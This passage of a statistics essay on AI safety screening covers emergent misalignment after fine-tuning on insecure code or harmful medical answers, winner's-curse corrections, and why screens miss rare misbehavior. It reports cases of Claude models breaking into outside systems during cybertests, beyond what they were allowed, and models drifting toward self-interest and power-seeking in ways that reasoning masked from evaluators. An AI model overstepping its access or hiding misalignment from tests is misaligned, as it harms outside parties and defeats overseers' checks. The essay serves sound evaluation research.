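The tests were two-sided, so a model with no real effect has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant increase with each seed. Among the 11 models with two seeds, chance alone would produce an average of 0.5 models with a significant increase on exactly one seed and 0.007 with a significant increase on both. The observed counts were three models with one and two models with both. Those two also easily pass the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

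One other result had a p-value below 0.05, but in the opposite direction. With seed 200, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct behaved slightly better after insecure code than after secure code (p = 0.038). Chance would produce about 0.6 such results on average in 23 tests, so it could explain this one.

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is "far from universal" because only two of 12 models, or 17%, showed it consistently. The evidence that those two are affected is strong, but the 17% depends heavily on the rule that a result must be significant with both seeds. This rule guards very well against false alarms but misses many real effects. If a test has 60% power in each run, a real effect will be significant in both runs only 36% of the time and in exactly one run 48% of the time. Three models had one significant result each, which is about what we might see if all three had real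 effects of moderate size.

Their averages support this. All six differences for those three models are positive, and the difference averaged over the two seeds is significant for each model (p ≈ 0.009 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and p < 0.001 for the other two). These p-values account for chance in the prompts and answers, but two runs are too few to estimate the recipe's average well. By this measure, training on insecure code damaged five of the 12 models.

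#### Significant with one seed, not with the other

To find out whether the two seeds differ in their effect on DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the auditor has to test one against the other. The table shows a significant result for seed 200 and a non-significant one for seed 100, but the difference between those results may itself be insignificant. The table therefore doesn't establish that the model became misaligned with seed 200 and stayed aligned with seed 100.

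Each p-value implies an approximate standard error, so we can test whether a model's two seeds differ. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the seeds' standard errors are about 1.06 and 0.89 points, so the 0.95-point gap between them has a standard error of √(1.06² + 0.89²), or 1.38. That gives a p-value of about 0.49, which is no evidence that the seeds differ. The p-value is roughly 0.14 for Llama-3.1-70B and roughly 0.07 for Qwen3-30B-Base, assuming each model's two seeds have equal standard errors.

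DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's standard errors are five or six times those of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The calculations exclude completions that reason about code, which may have left few usable answers from the base model. With seed 100, the base model's 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 3.4 points, so the true effect could be zero or larger than the 3.06 points measured for DeepSeek-V3.1 with the same seed.

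The opposite mistake is to dismiss a strong result because another seed did not reproduce it. The 20 retrainings in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* showed that runs of one recipe can differ enormously. Llama-3.1-70B's result with seed 200 is very unlikely to be measurement error, so anyone who has the seed-200 model should treat it as misaligned, regardless of the result with seed 100.

#### New questions, new training data

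The originally discovered misbehavior also reappeared in a new training run, but less often. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and asked it the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected. The model gave misaligned answers 7.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the secure-code control. The original rate was 20%. The drop could be due to the different training run or to the way Betley and colleagues had picked the questions.

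A model that resists one kind of bad data may not resist another. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the 12 open models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became significantly misaligned on the same 240 prompts. Some of those prompts concern safety and harm, which is close to what the medical data taught, so they partly tested the training task itself.

They also checked whether the models became less truthful on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Ten of the 12 models had the same result for both kinds of training data: six became less truthful after both and four after neither. Chance alone would produce about six matches (p = 0.072). This is suggestive evidence that susceptibility depends partly on the model, but 12 models are too few to settle it.

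### When is an earlier checkpoint safe?

Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints throughout the 40 steps of training on insecure code, hoping to find one that had learned the task but was not yet misaligned. For each of the seven misaligned runs, they worked backward from the last checkpoint until they reached one they counted as safe, meaning that its difference from the control had a p-value of at least 0.05. On average, these checkpoints had learned 93% of the task, and five of the seven had learned at least 90%.

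In the clearest case, DeepSeek-V3.1 with seed 100 stayed close to its control until step 8, when it had already learned 93% of the task. Its alignment then fell sharply, so stopping early would probably have avoided most of the damage in that run.

The rule is much less reliable where the measurements are noisy. With seed 200, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base passed as safe at step 36. Four steps later, at the end of the run, its measured difference was 2.29 points. If the standard error was about the same at both steps, the difference at step 36 could have been as large as 1.7 points without being significant. Qwen3-235B counts as misaligned with smaller differences, of 1.02 and 1.21 points.

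Working backward adds another problem, because the search stops at the first checkpoint that passes. Suppose the last four checkpoints are all misaligned and each test has 80% power. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of the four passes is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The developer would then keep a misaligned checkpoint and report that stopping early had worked.

An equivalence test with a margin of, say, 0.5 points would be a better rule. With a standard error of 0.17 points, a checkpoint whose measured difference is 0.2 would pass, because its whole 90% confidence interval lies below the margin. With a standard error of 0.89, even a measured difference of zero would fail, and the developer would have to collect more responses. The developer should then test the chosen checkpoint on new prompts, for the same reason as a flagged one.

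Schreiber and Goldstein tested two early-stopped models under new conditions, using system prompts (standing instructions to the model) designed to draw out bad behavior. Under three prompts that told Qwen3-235B to be malicious, to be evil or to write insecure code, the early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained version and 21–27% for the secure-code control. The checkpoint had apparently already acquired much of the misalignment, and the ordinary prompts did not reveal it. The early-stopped version of DeepSeek-V3.1 did better. Under the "evil" prompt, it gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the control's 36% than to the fully trained version's 74%.

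### Testing a trend across checkpoints

Testing every checkpoint separately is often the wrong way to find out whether misbehavior grows during training, because that is a single hypothesis that can be checked with one test.

Suppose five checkpoints from one run answer 500 prompts each and give 8, 10, 13, 16 and 18 bad responses, in order. Against the 2% baseline, the fifth checkpoint has a p-value of 0.013 and the fourth 0.047. Neither is significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction, so an auditor who tests the checkpoints one by one would flag nothing, even though the counts rise at every step.

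A standard test for trend numbers the checkpoints −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and calculates

z = Σ sᵢxᵢ / √(n × p × (1 − p) × Σ sᵢ²),

where sᵢ is a checkpoint's number, xᵢ is its count of bad responses, n is the number of prompts per checkpoint and p is the overall misbehavior rate. The numerator is large when the bad responses are concentrated in the later checkpoints. Here p is 65/2,500, or 2.6%, and z is 26/11.3, or 2.3. The p-value for a rising trend is 0.010, and it needs no correction because there was only one test. If all five checkpoints answer the same prompts, the test is slightly too cautious, since difficult prompts raise every count and mostly cancel out.

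The auditor has to choose the checkpoints and the direction before seeing the results. Evenly spaced weights suit a gradual rise, but DeepSeek-V3.1 barely changed for several steps and then deteriorated quickly. An auditor who expects a late jump would do better to compare the last two checkpoints with the first three.

A significant upward trend in one run shows that its later checkpoints misbehave more than its earlier ones, but not that the training recipe makes models worse over time, because a single run's behavior can drift up or down by chance. To test the recipe, the auditor should calculate one slope per run and treat the slopes as the data. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of misbehavior rising in all of five independent runs would be 1 in 32 (p = 0.03), no matter how many prompts each checkpoint answered.

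## How far should the measured rate of a selected model be corrected?

A checkpoint can fail every retest and still misbehave less often than its first result suggested. In the running example, the worst of the 200 checkpoints typically gives 32 bad responses, a rate of 6.4%, although no checkpoint has a true rate above 5%. Its measured rate is the highest partly because its true rate is high and partly by chance. The most extreme of many noisy estimates tends to overstate the true value, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

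The same error occurs at the other end of the ranking, where it favors the developer. If all 200 checkpoints misbehave 2% of the time, the one with the fewest bad responses will have only 2.6 on average, or 0.5%. A developer who released that checkpoint and published its measured rate would understate its misbehavior by a factor of about four.

### How large the bias is

*Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023), a study of genetic research, distinguishes two sources of the bias. Ranking bias comes from comparing many candidates and looking at the top of the list, while selection bias comes from reporting only results that pass a threshold. Selection bias can affect even a single candidate.

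The second kind is worst when the test is weak. Suppose a checkpoint has a true rate of 3% and is flagged if it gives 16 or more bad responses in 500. It is flagged 43% of the time, and its measured rate in those cases averages 3.7%, so its excess over the 2% baseline looks 70% larger than it is. A checkpoint with a true rate of 5% nearly always reaches the threshold, so its measured rate after a flag averages 5.04%, which is hardly biased.

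Ranking bias depends on how much the models' true scores differ. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, prove that for models sharing one test set, the winner's score overstates the best model's true score most, on average, when all the models are equally good. If one model is far ahead, it wins regardless of noise, so selection adds little bias. Among equal models, the bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test questions, so quadrupling the questions halves it.

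Suppose a developer tests ten release candidates on 500 prompts each, and all ten have a true misbehavior rate of 2%. The lowest measured rate will be 1.1% on average. The choice can still be a good one even though the winner's measured rate is too low. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the error in the winner's estimated value from regret, which is the loss from not picking the best option. Regret depends only on which candidate the developer picks. In the paper's simulations of business experiments, ranking by uncorrected results gave the lowest regret because it used all the data to choose. So the developer can pick a model by its raw results, but should not publish the winning score as its misbehavior rate.

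### Shrinking toward the average

One correction needs no new data. It moves each measured rate part of the way toward the average of all the models:

estimate = average + b × (measured rate − average).

To choose b, suppose the true rates vary around the average with standard deviation s, and each measurement has a standard error of e. The estimate misses a share 1 − b of the real difference and keeps a share b of the measurement error. If the two are unrelated, the average squared error is

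(1 − b)² × s² + b² × e².

This is smallest when (1 − b) × s² equals b × e², which gives

b = h² = s² / (s² + e²).

If the true rates and the errors both follow normal distributions, no other estimate has a smaller average squared error. When the models barely differ, h² is near 0 and the estimate stays close to the average. As the measurements become more precise, h² approaches 1 and the correction shrinks toward zero.

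Suppose the average rate is 2%, the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and testing each checkpoint on 500 prompts gives a standard error of 0.63 points. Then h² is 0.25/0.65, or 0.39. For a checkpoint measured at 4.5%, the corrected estimate is 2% + 0.39 × 2.5 points, or about 3%. This estimate has a standard error of 0.39 points, so the true rate is probably between 2.2% and 3.7%. If the 4.5% had come from 2,000 prompts, h² would be 0.72 and the estimate would be 3.8%.

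With these numbers, the correction is nearly the same as adding 783 imaginary responses, with the average rate of bad ones, to the 500 real responses. This method also works for rates near zero, where the normal distribution fits badly. A checkpoint with no bad responses in 500 gets an estimate of 1.2%, so finding none is only moderate evidence that a model misbehaves less often than the rest.

Shrinkage can reverse the order of models when they answer different numbers of prompts, but not when they all answer the same number. For example, a checkpoint's measured rate of 5% on 100 prompts shrinks to 2.3%, while another's rate of 4% on 500 prompts shrinks only to 2.8%.

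The auditor can estimate both the average and s from all the models in the screen, then use these estimates to correct each model's rate. This method, called empirical Bayes, assumes that the models are comparable. An auditor who pooled early, half-trained checkpoints with release candidates would correct the candidates toward an average that has little to do with them.

### When a few models are much worse

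The formula can fail badly in the running example because the true rates form two separate groups, 190 checkpoints at 2% and 10 at 5%, rather than a bell curve around the average of 2.15%. The true spread is 0.65 points and h² is 0.50, so the formula halves the distance between each checkpoint's measured rate and the average.

*Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) describes the alternative, in which each case is either null or not. The estimate is then an average of the two groups' rates, weighted using the local false discovery rate, which is the probability that the case is null given its data. A checkpoint with 20 bad responses has a 39% chance of being harmless, so its expected rate is 0.39 × 2% + 0.61 × 5%, or 3.8%.

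| Bad responses in 500 | Measured rate | Shrinkage formula | Two-group model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| 16 | 3.2% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 4.0% | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| 22 | 4.4% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| 25 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| 32 | 6.4% | 4.3% | 5.0% |

The two-group model corrects a result of 16 bad responses much more strongly than the formula does, but it does not correct a result of 25. It raises the estimate for a result of 22 above the measured rate, because a checkpoint with that many bad responses almost certainly belongs to the worse group, which usually gives slightly more.

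The shrinkage formula halves the mean squared error across all 200 checkpoints, but the improvement comes entirely from the harmless ones. Their typical error falls from 0.63 percentage points to 0.32, while that of the 10 worse checkpoints rises from 0.97 points to 1.5. If the auditor rejected any model with a corrected rate above 4%, a checkpoint would need 30 bad responses to fail, and about eight of the 10 worse checkpoints would pass. A method that is more accurate on average can therefore be the wrong choice for a safety screen, which is meant to find the unusual models.

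The two-group model also has a weakness, because someone has to specify the groups. The table uses the true rates and the true 5% share of worse checkpoints. If the screen also contained a checkpoint with a true rate of 3%, that checkpoint would typically give 15 bad responses, and the model would estimate its rate at 2.04%. Intermediate estimates can also mislead. The model estimates a rate of 3.8% for a checkpoint with 20 bad responses, but no checkpoint in the example has that rate, so it is more informative to report the probability that the checkpoint belongs to each group than the averaged rate.

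There is a more flexible method that assumes neither a bell curve nor two groups. Forde and colleagues describe it for scores measured in standard errors:

corrected score = measured score + slope of the logarithm of the score distribution.

Where scores just below the measured one are much more common, the slope is negative and the correction lowers the estimate, because the model's true rate is more likely to be below the measured rate than above it. Between two groups, the slope can be positive, which is why the estimate for 22 bad responses went up.

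The slope is hard to estimate at the extremes, where the auditor most needs it, because a screen has few results there. The local false discovery rate has the same problem. Efron's main example compared 6,033 genes between men with and without prostate cancer. One band of high scores contained 17 genes, compared with 2.68 expected by chance alone, so about one in six was probably a false lead. Few screens of AI models are large enough for this kind of counting.

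### Models that rewrite their own instructions

The best measurements of the winner's curse in language models concern accuracy. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models improve their own instructions. In each round, a model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The program scored these on the same small set of questions in every round and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 questions that were not used for selection.

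Their pre-registered experiment tested four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of each. The final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points when the selection set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. If the square-root rule holds, sixteen times as many questions should cut the bias to about a quarter, or 3 to 5 points, so the results roughly match the theory for equal models.

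Some reported gains were entirely false. On a task of sorting bank customers' messages, the average reported gain for loops with 16 questions was 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

#### Why better acceptance rules did not help

A loop that tests rewrites can be improved by accepting only those whose shrunken estimated effect is positive. Suppose the average rewrite lowers accuracy by 4 points, and the standard deviations are 5 points for the true effects and 8 points for the measurement error. The shrunken estimate is then positive only if the measured gain exceeds 4 × 8²/5², or about 10 points. A loop that accepts any measured gain would accept many harmful rewrites.

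Hu and Tang tested a rule of this kind, with the average and spread taken from earlier pilot runs. It made better decisions on isolated comparisons with fresh questions, but over whole runs it ended 2.1 points below the simple keep-if-better rule (standard error 1.1). A rule that chose a rewrite on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below (standard error 1.2). Neither difference is clearly real, but neither rule showed the expected improvement. Requiring statistical significance was much worse on one task, where it lost 7 points for the smaller model and 12 for the larger.

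Their suggested explanation, which their experiments do not isolate, is that an instruction that won by luck keeps its inflated score because the questions don't change. Later rewrites have to beat that score, so the simple rule is already stricter than it looks, and a second correction may reject too many real improvements.

Shrinking the reported gains afterwards removed most of the overstatement on average across 151 runs with 16 questions, but the average errors for particular combinations of model and task still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. A set of unusually easy questions raises every candidate's score, so comparing the candidates with each other cannot reveal the problem.

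Testing the first and last instructions on 64 new questions did better, removing the average bias and cutting the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. It took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop itself. But an error of 5.7 points is as large as many of the gains, and Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred new questions.

These results come from classification and arithmetic tasks with fixed correct answers and no judge, not from measurements of misbehavior. The same reasoning applies to any search that keeps the version with the lowest misbehavior score, including the automated search through roughly 150 training methods described at the start, but the size of the bias may differ. Rare misbehavior is also easy to miss, because a model with a true rate of 2% has a 72% chance of giving no bad responses to 16 prompts. A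 search using so few prompts would soon find a version with a perfect score and be unable to detect any further improvement.

### Choosing the prompts is also a selection

A researcher can fix the model in advance and still select the prompts. Betley and colleagues, for example, measured a 20% rate of emergent misalignment on eight selected questions and a 6% rate on 48 preregistered ones.

Chance is one of two things that could produce such a gap. Suppose a researcher asks 48 questions that all have a true rate of 6%, then reports the eight with the highest measured rates. Those eight would average about 18% by luck alone with 10 answers per question, or about 10% with 100. If the researcher then collected new answers to the same eight questions, the average would fall back to about 6% in either case.

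The other possibility is that some questions do draw out more misbehavior. Then the researcher would keep getting 20% on repeated runs of the eight questions, and the figure would be accurate for them but too high for questions in general. Auditors often search for the prompts that make a model behave worst. This is a good way to prove that a behavior exists, but the rate on those prompts is a poor estimate of how often users will encounter it.

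Choosing among whole benchmarks has the same effect. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code training on GPT-4o, misbehavior rose by 13.4 percentage points on their own set of 240 prompts and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. Both results are legitimate, but reporting only the second would make the increase look about 1.7 times as large.

### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Cost | Main assumption |
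|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompts for the selected model | More responses, but from one model only | The new prompts represent the same kind of use, and the judge is unbiased |
| Splitting the original responses | A weaker screen and a less precise estimate | The two halves are independent |
| Shrinkage formula | No extra responses | The true rates form a single bell-shaped group |
| Two-group model | No extra responses | The auditor knows or can estimate both groups |
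| Selection-adjusted interval | Very wide intervals near the threshold | The auditor knows the exact selection rule |

Splitting means choosing the model on one part of the data and estimating its rate on the rest. If the auditor divides each checkpoint's 500 responses in half, the standard error of the estimate grows by a factor of 1.4. The screen also becomes less sensitive. With 250 prompts and the usual 5% significance level, it flags 81% of checkpoints with a true rate of 5%, instead of 98%. The auditor can recover some precision with cross-fitting, which swaps the two halves and averages the results, but may select a different model from each half, in which case the average doesn't estimate either model's rate.

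Selection-adjusted intervals use all the data and show which true rates are consistent with the result, given that it passed the threshold. For a checkpoint with exactly 16 bad responses, the minimum for being flagged, the ordinary 95% interval is 1.8% to 5.1% and the adjusted interval is 0% to 4.7%. The adjusted interval extends to 0% because any flagged checkpoint, even one with a very low true rate, must have at least 16 bad responses. For 25 bad responses, the interval barely changes, from 3.3–7.3% to 3.0–7.3%. These intervals correct for the threshold but not for picking the worst of the flagged checkpoints.

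No single remedy has done best in comparisons from other fields. Forde and colleagues tested several on simulated and real genetic data. Point estimates based on the same conditioning idea tended to do poorly, while the other methods performed similarly. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, cross-fitting removed bias best when the options were similar, and the uncorrected estimate did best when they were very different. Correcting the bias usually made estimates more variable. One hybrid method, designed to keep adjusted intervals from becoming too long, still gave wider intervals than necessary.

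For AI models, fresh prompts are usually the best choice, because the auditor needs them for only one checkpoint. In the running example, 2,000 new responses add 2% to the screen's 100,000 and let the auditor estimate a misbehavior rate of 2% with a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. Shrinkage is more useful when new responses are expensive or when the auditor wants reasonable estimates for all 200 checkpoints.

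Retest results stay unbiased only if the developer doesn't use them to select a model again. Suppose a developer retests the three candidates with the lowest initial rates on 2,000 new prompts each, then releases the one with the lowest new rate and reports that rate. If all three truly misbehave 2% of the time, the reported rate will average about 1.7%.

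## What real misbehavior can a careful screen miss?

Retests on new prompts remove most false flags, but only flagged checkpoints are retested. An unflagged checkpoint may still misbehave, even if its score was perfect.

Suppose a checkpoint gives no bad responses to 500 independent prompts. If its true misbehavior rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^500. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

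p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) = 0.6%.

A checkpoint with a true misbehavior rate of 0.6% would show no bad responses in about one out of 20 tests of roughly 500 prompts. After a test with no bad responses, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 0.6%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives almost the same limit. At a rate of 0.6%, a million conversations that resemble the test prompts would include about 6,000 bad responses.

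| Prompts, all with acceptable responses | Upper limit on the true rate | Bad responses per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

These limits assume that the prompts are unrelated and that the judge catches every bad response. If the 500 prompts are 50 scenarios in ten versions each, and all versions of a scenario succeed or fail together, the test provides only as much evidence as 50 unrelated prompts, and the limit rises to 5.8%.

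The limit also fails for a checkpoint that the developer picked because it gave no bad responses. If all 200 checkpoints in a screen had a true rate of 0.6%, about ten would give no bad responses by chance. To get a limit that holds for all such checkpoints at once, the auditor can divide the 5% error rate by 200 (a Bonferroni correction), which raises the limit to 1.6%.

### Small increases over a baseline

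An increase in misbehavior is harder to detect when harmless models also misbehave sometimes. In the running example, the uncorrected test misses a checkpoint with a true rate of 3% more than half the time. The next table shows roughly how many prompts a single test at the 5% level needs to distinguish various true rates from the 2% baseline.

| True rate | Prompts for 80% power | Prompts for 95% power |
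|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 390 |
| 3% | 1,400 | 2,600 |
| 2.5% | 5,200 | 9,500 |
| 2.2% | 31,000 | 56,000 |

Comparing two measured rates requires more replies. Published rates of emergent misalignment in open models are often below 1%, and Kaplan calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each model to distinguish 0.4% from 0.9% with 80% power. In Kaplan's own data, correlation between different wordings of a question increased the variance up to threefold, which could raise the requirement to 12,000 replies per model.

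An auditor who finds no significant difference should therefore report how large a difference the test could have missed. Kaplan does this with an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the entire 90% confidence interval. Suppose a checkpoint gives 11 bad responses in 500, a rate of 2.2%. The interval for its difference from the baseline runs from about −0.9 to 1.3 percentage points, so the bound is 1.3 points and the true rate could be as high as 3.3%. With 110 bad responses in 5,000, the measured rate is the same but the bound shrinks to 0.5 points.

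The equivalence test described earlier checks whether the difference lies within a margin the auditor chose in advance. A bound lets readers apply their own margins, so two readers can see the same 1.3 points and disagree about whether the checkpoint is safe enough.

### Setting the threshold by what each mistake costs

Most of the corrections for multiple testing fix the rate of false flags and leave the rate of misses to follow from it. Harvey and Liu (2020), in *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics*, estimate both, using a double bootstrap. For a set of investment strategies, it works like this:

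1. Assume that some share of the strategies, say 10%, really make money.
2. Resample the months, and find the 10% of strategies with the highest t-statistics in the resample.
3. Go back to the original data. Give those strategies the average returns they had in the resample, and set the average return of all the others to zero. The researcher now has artificial data in which the real strategies are known.
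4. Resample the months of the artificial data 1,000 times. Apply the test each time, and count its false discoveries and misses.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a hundred times and average the results.

The first resampling allows for uncertainty about which strategies are real, and the second measures how well the test finds them. Both keep whole months together, as Fama and French did.

Harvey and Liu define the miss rate as the share of unflagged strategies that are real. If a test finds three of five skilled managers among 100 and makes no false discoveries, its miss rate is 2/97. Among 1,000 managers, the same result gives a rate of 2/997, which they consider more impressive. This definition suits an investor better than a safety auditor. A developer could lower the miss rate by adding harmless checkpoints to the screen, even though it would still miss the same bad ones. Power, the share of real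 cases a test finds, is 3/5 in both examples and would not change with the added checkpoints.

The method can measure how badly a test performs on real data. When 2% of funds were skilled, and those funds had an average alpha of almost 11% a year, the best version of Fama and French's test failed to detect any skill in 86.9% of simulations at the 5% significance level. When 5% of funds were skilled, it failed in 33.6%.

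A screening team can also set a threshold by deciding how much worse a false discovery is than a miss. For 484 investment strategies, of which 10% were assumed to be real, a false discovery rate of 5% required a t-statistic of 2.4. An investor who considers a false discovery five times as costly as a miss would accept five misses for each false discovery. That ratio required a t-statistic of 2.6.

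#### A version for 200 checkpoints

A safety auditor usually has the opposite priorities. Suppose a retest costs $1,000 and always reveals whether a checkpoint is bad, while a missed bad checkpoint costs $20,000 to find and replace later. The expected cost of the running example is then

cost = $1,000 × flags + $20,000 × missed checkpoints.

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a miss that costs $100,000.

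| Bad responses needed for a flag | Expected flags | Bad checkpoints missed, out of 10 | Cost if a miss costs $20,000 | Cost if a miss costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25.4 | 0.1 | $27,500 | $36,200 |
| 16 | 18.7 | 0.2 | $22,700 | $38,600 |
| 17 | 14.5 | 0.3 | $21,400 | $48,900 |
| 18 | 12.0 | 0.6 | $23,200 | $68,000 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 1.3 | $34,800 | $136,800 |
| 23 (Bonferroni) | 6.9 | 3.1 | $69,500 | $319,700 |

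The threshold with the lowest loss is 17 bad responses in one case and 15 in the other. The loss at Bonferroni's threshold is more than three times the minimum in the first case and almost nine times in the second. Small errors in the threshold matter little, since 16 is only slightly worse than the best threshold in either case.

Under Harvey and Liu's rule, the target in the first case is 20 false flags per miss, because a miss is 20 times as bad as a false flag. A threshold of 17 gives about 14 false flags per miss and a threshold of 16 gives about 45, so the rule also leads to 17. They acknowledge that the rule is a shortcut. It makes the total harm from false flags equal to the total harm from misses, which does not always minimize their sum.

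The answer depends much more on how often the bad checkpoints misbehave. If the ten checkpoints had a true rate of 3% instead of 5%, a threshold of 17 would miss about two-thirds of them, and the least costly threshold, if each miss costs $20,000, would fall to 13. A real auditor doesn't know the true rates, and the double bootstrap uses the observed rates, which chance inflates. In a screen of 200 harmless checkpoints, the ten worst average about 3.4%, and an auditor who assumed that 5% of the checkpoints were bad would treat those ten as truly bad. Harvey and Liu caution against using the method when the assumed share is very small and the data are noisy, which describes many safety screens. It would be sensible to calculate the least costly threshold for several plausible rates and lean toward the lowest.

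### When one incident is enough

A rate test measures how often a model does something, but for the most severe acts, a developer may need to know only whether the model has ever done them. A model that breaks into strangers' computers in one of every 100,000 tasks would almost always pass a screen of 500 prompts, yet it would break in about ten times over a million tasks.

If a harmless model would never do something, a single real case has zero probability under the null hypothesis, and correcting for multiple testing doesn't change that. But someone has to read the transcript to confirm that the case is real. If an AI judge wrongly reports a break-in for one in every 1,000 responses, a screen of 100,000 responses would produce about 100 false reports, so a single unchecked report is very weak evidence.

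Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four confirmed cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same partner company. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

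The rate of such incidents per transcript does not predict how often a model would do this when it had the chance. Anthropic found the first three in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. After a fourth turned up in transcripts that the scan had left out, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, which gives a rate of one in 120 million. The second rate is much lower mainly because the wider search covered many tasks that gave a model little opportunity to break into anything.

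The wider search could also have missed incidents. An automated scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but zero misses in four cases doesn't rule out a high miss rate. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

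Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) provides a more useful denominator, 43 runs of a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave the exercise to Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. The interval applies only to this exercise under these conditions, and the rate could be very different in ordinary use with safeguards.

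Even a confirmed incident does not show that the training recipe tends to produce such behavior. The test environment may have been unusual, and another run of the same recipe might behave differently. Nine incidents in one exercise are better evidence than one, but they still concern a single model.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described the last two, both alignment problems, in earlier system cards. Those earlier reports make a lasting trait more plausible than the incidents alone would, though only a comparison of several training runs could show that the training recipe produces it reliably. The developer can restrict the model involved before making that comparison.

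### A shift that appeared only with reasoning off

A screen can miss some misbehavior however large the sample, because a test can be very precise about the conditions the auditor chose and reveal nothing about others. Kaplan's study of drift, a change in a model's tendencies after further training, contains a clear example.

Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of training answers that were subtly harmful. Llama answers directly, while Qwen can reason in writing first, and users can turn this off. For each model, the control was a version trained only on correct answers to the same questions.

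The main test had 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more access or resources than its task required. Each question was worded six ways. Another 30 questions were about accepting human oversight, and 35 prompts were plainly harmful requests. A separate AI model labeled the replies, and Kaplan calculated the confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, each with all its wordings.

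In the null test, repeated samples from the same version differed no more often than chance would produce. On self-interest, the test had 80% power to detect a shift of about 3 percentage points in Qwen with reasoning on. Answers varied more in Llama and in Qwen with reasoning off, so a shift there had to be about 6.5 to 11 points to be detected with the same power. For harmful requests, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points.

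This table shows how far the share of acceptable answers about self-interest fell below the control, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen showed no detectable shift until 90% of the training answers were harmful. At 75% harmful answers, the equivalence bound was 2.9 points, which an auditor could easily have accepted as good evidence of safety. The same weights showed a 30-point shift with reasoning off. The model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

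The bound was reasonable for the setting in which Kaplan measured it. Ten times as many prompts would have tightened it and made the auditor more confident, but would have provided no information about the other setting. This matters because companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money.

A little reasoning hid most of the shift. At 75% harmful answers, 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) of reasoning reduced it from 21 points to 5. Meaningless filler of the same length seemed to have about half the effect, though that result is much less certain. Kaplan suggests that training on answers without reasoning mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning restores the effect of its original safety training. Reasoning also pushed every version's score toward 100%, which leaves less room for differences, but this cannot explain a 30-point gap.

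A single overall score could have hidden the problem as well. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behavior, training on harmful answers lowered the overall share of acceptable answers by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. The share for self-interest fell by about 18 points. (With new questions the fall was 12 points, the kind of shrinkage that the winner's curse would lead one to expect.)

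Access to the model's internals would have helped, but only with a matched control. Kaplan measured how far Qwen's internal activity moved in a direction associated with seeking power. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, the activity moved 71% of the way to its position at 100%. But training the control on correct answers alone caused a shift about twice as large as the additional shift from harmful answers, so anyone without that control would have raised a false alarm about a harmless model.

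Most versions come from a single training run, and differences between servers changed some results by up to 3 points. These problems are too small to explain the gap between reasoning on and off, but they make it less certain exactly where the shift emerges. Larger models may also behave differently.

### When the test differs from real use

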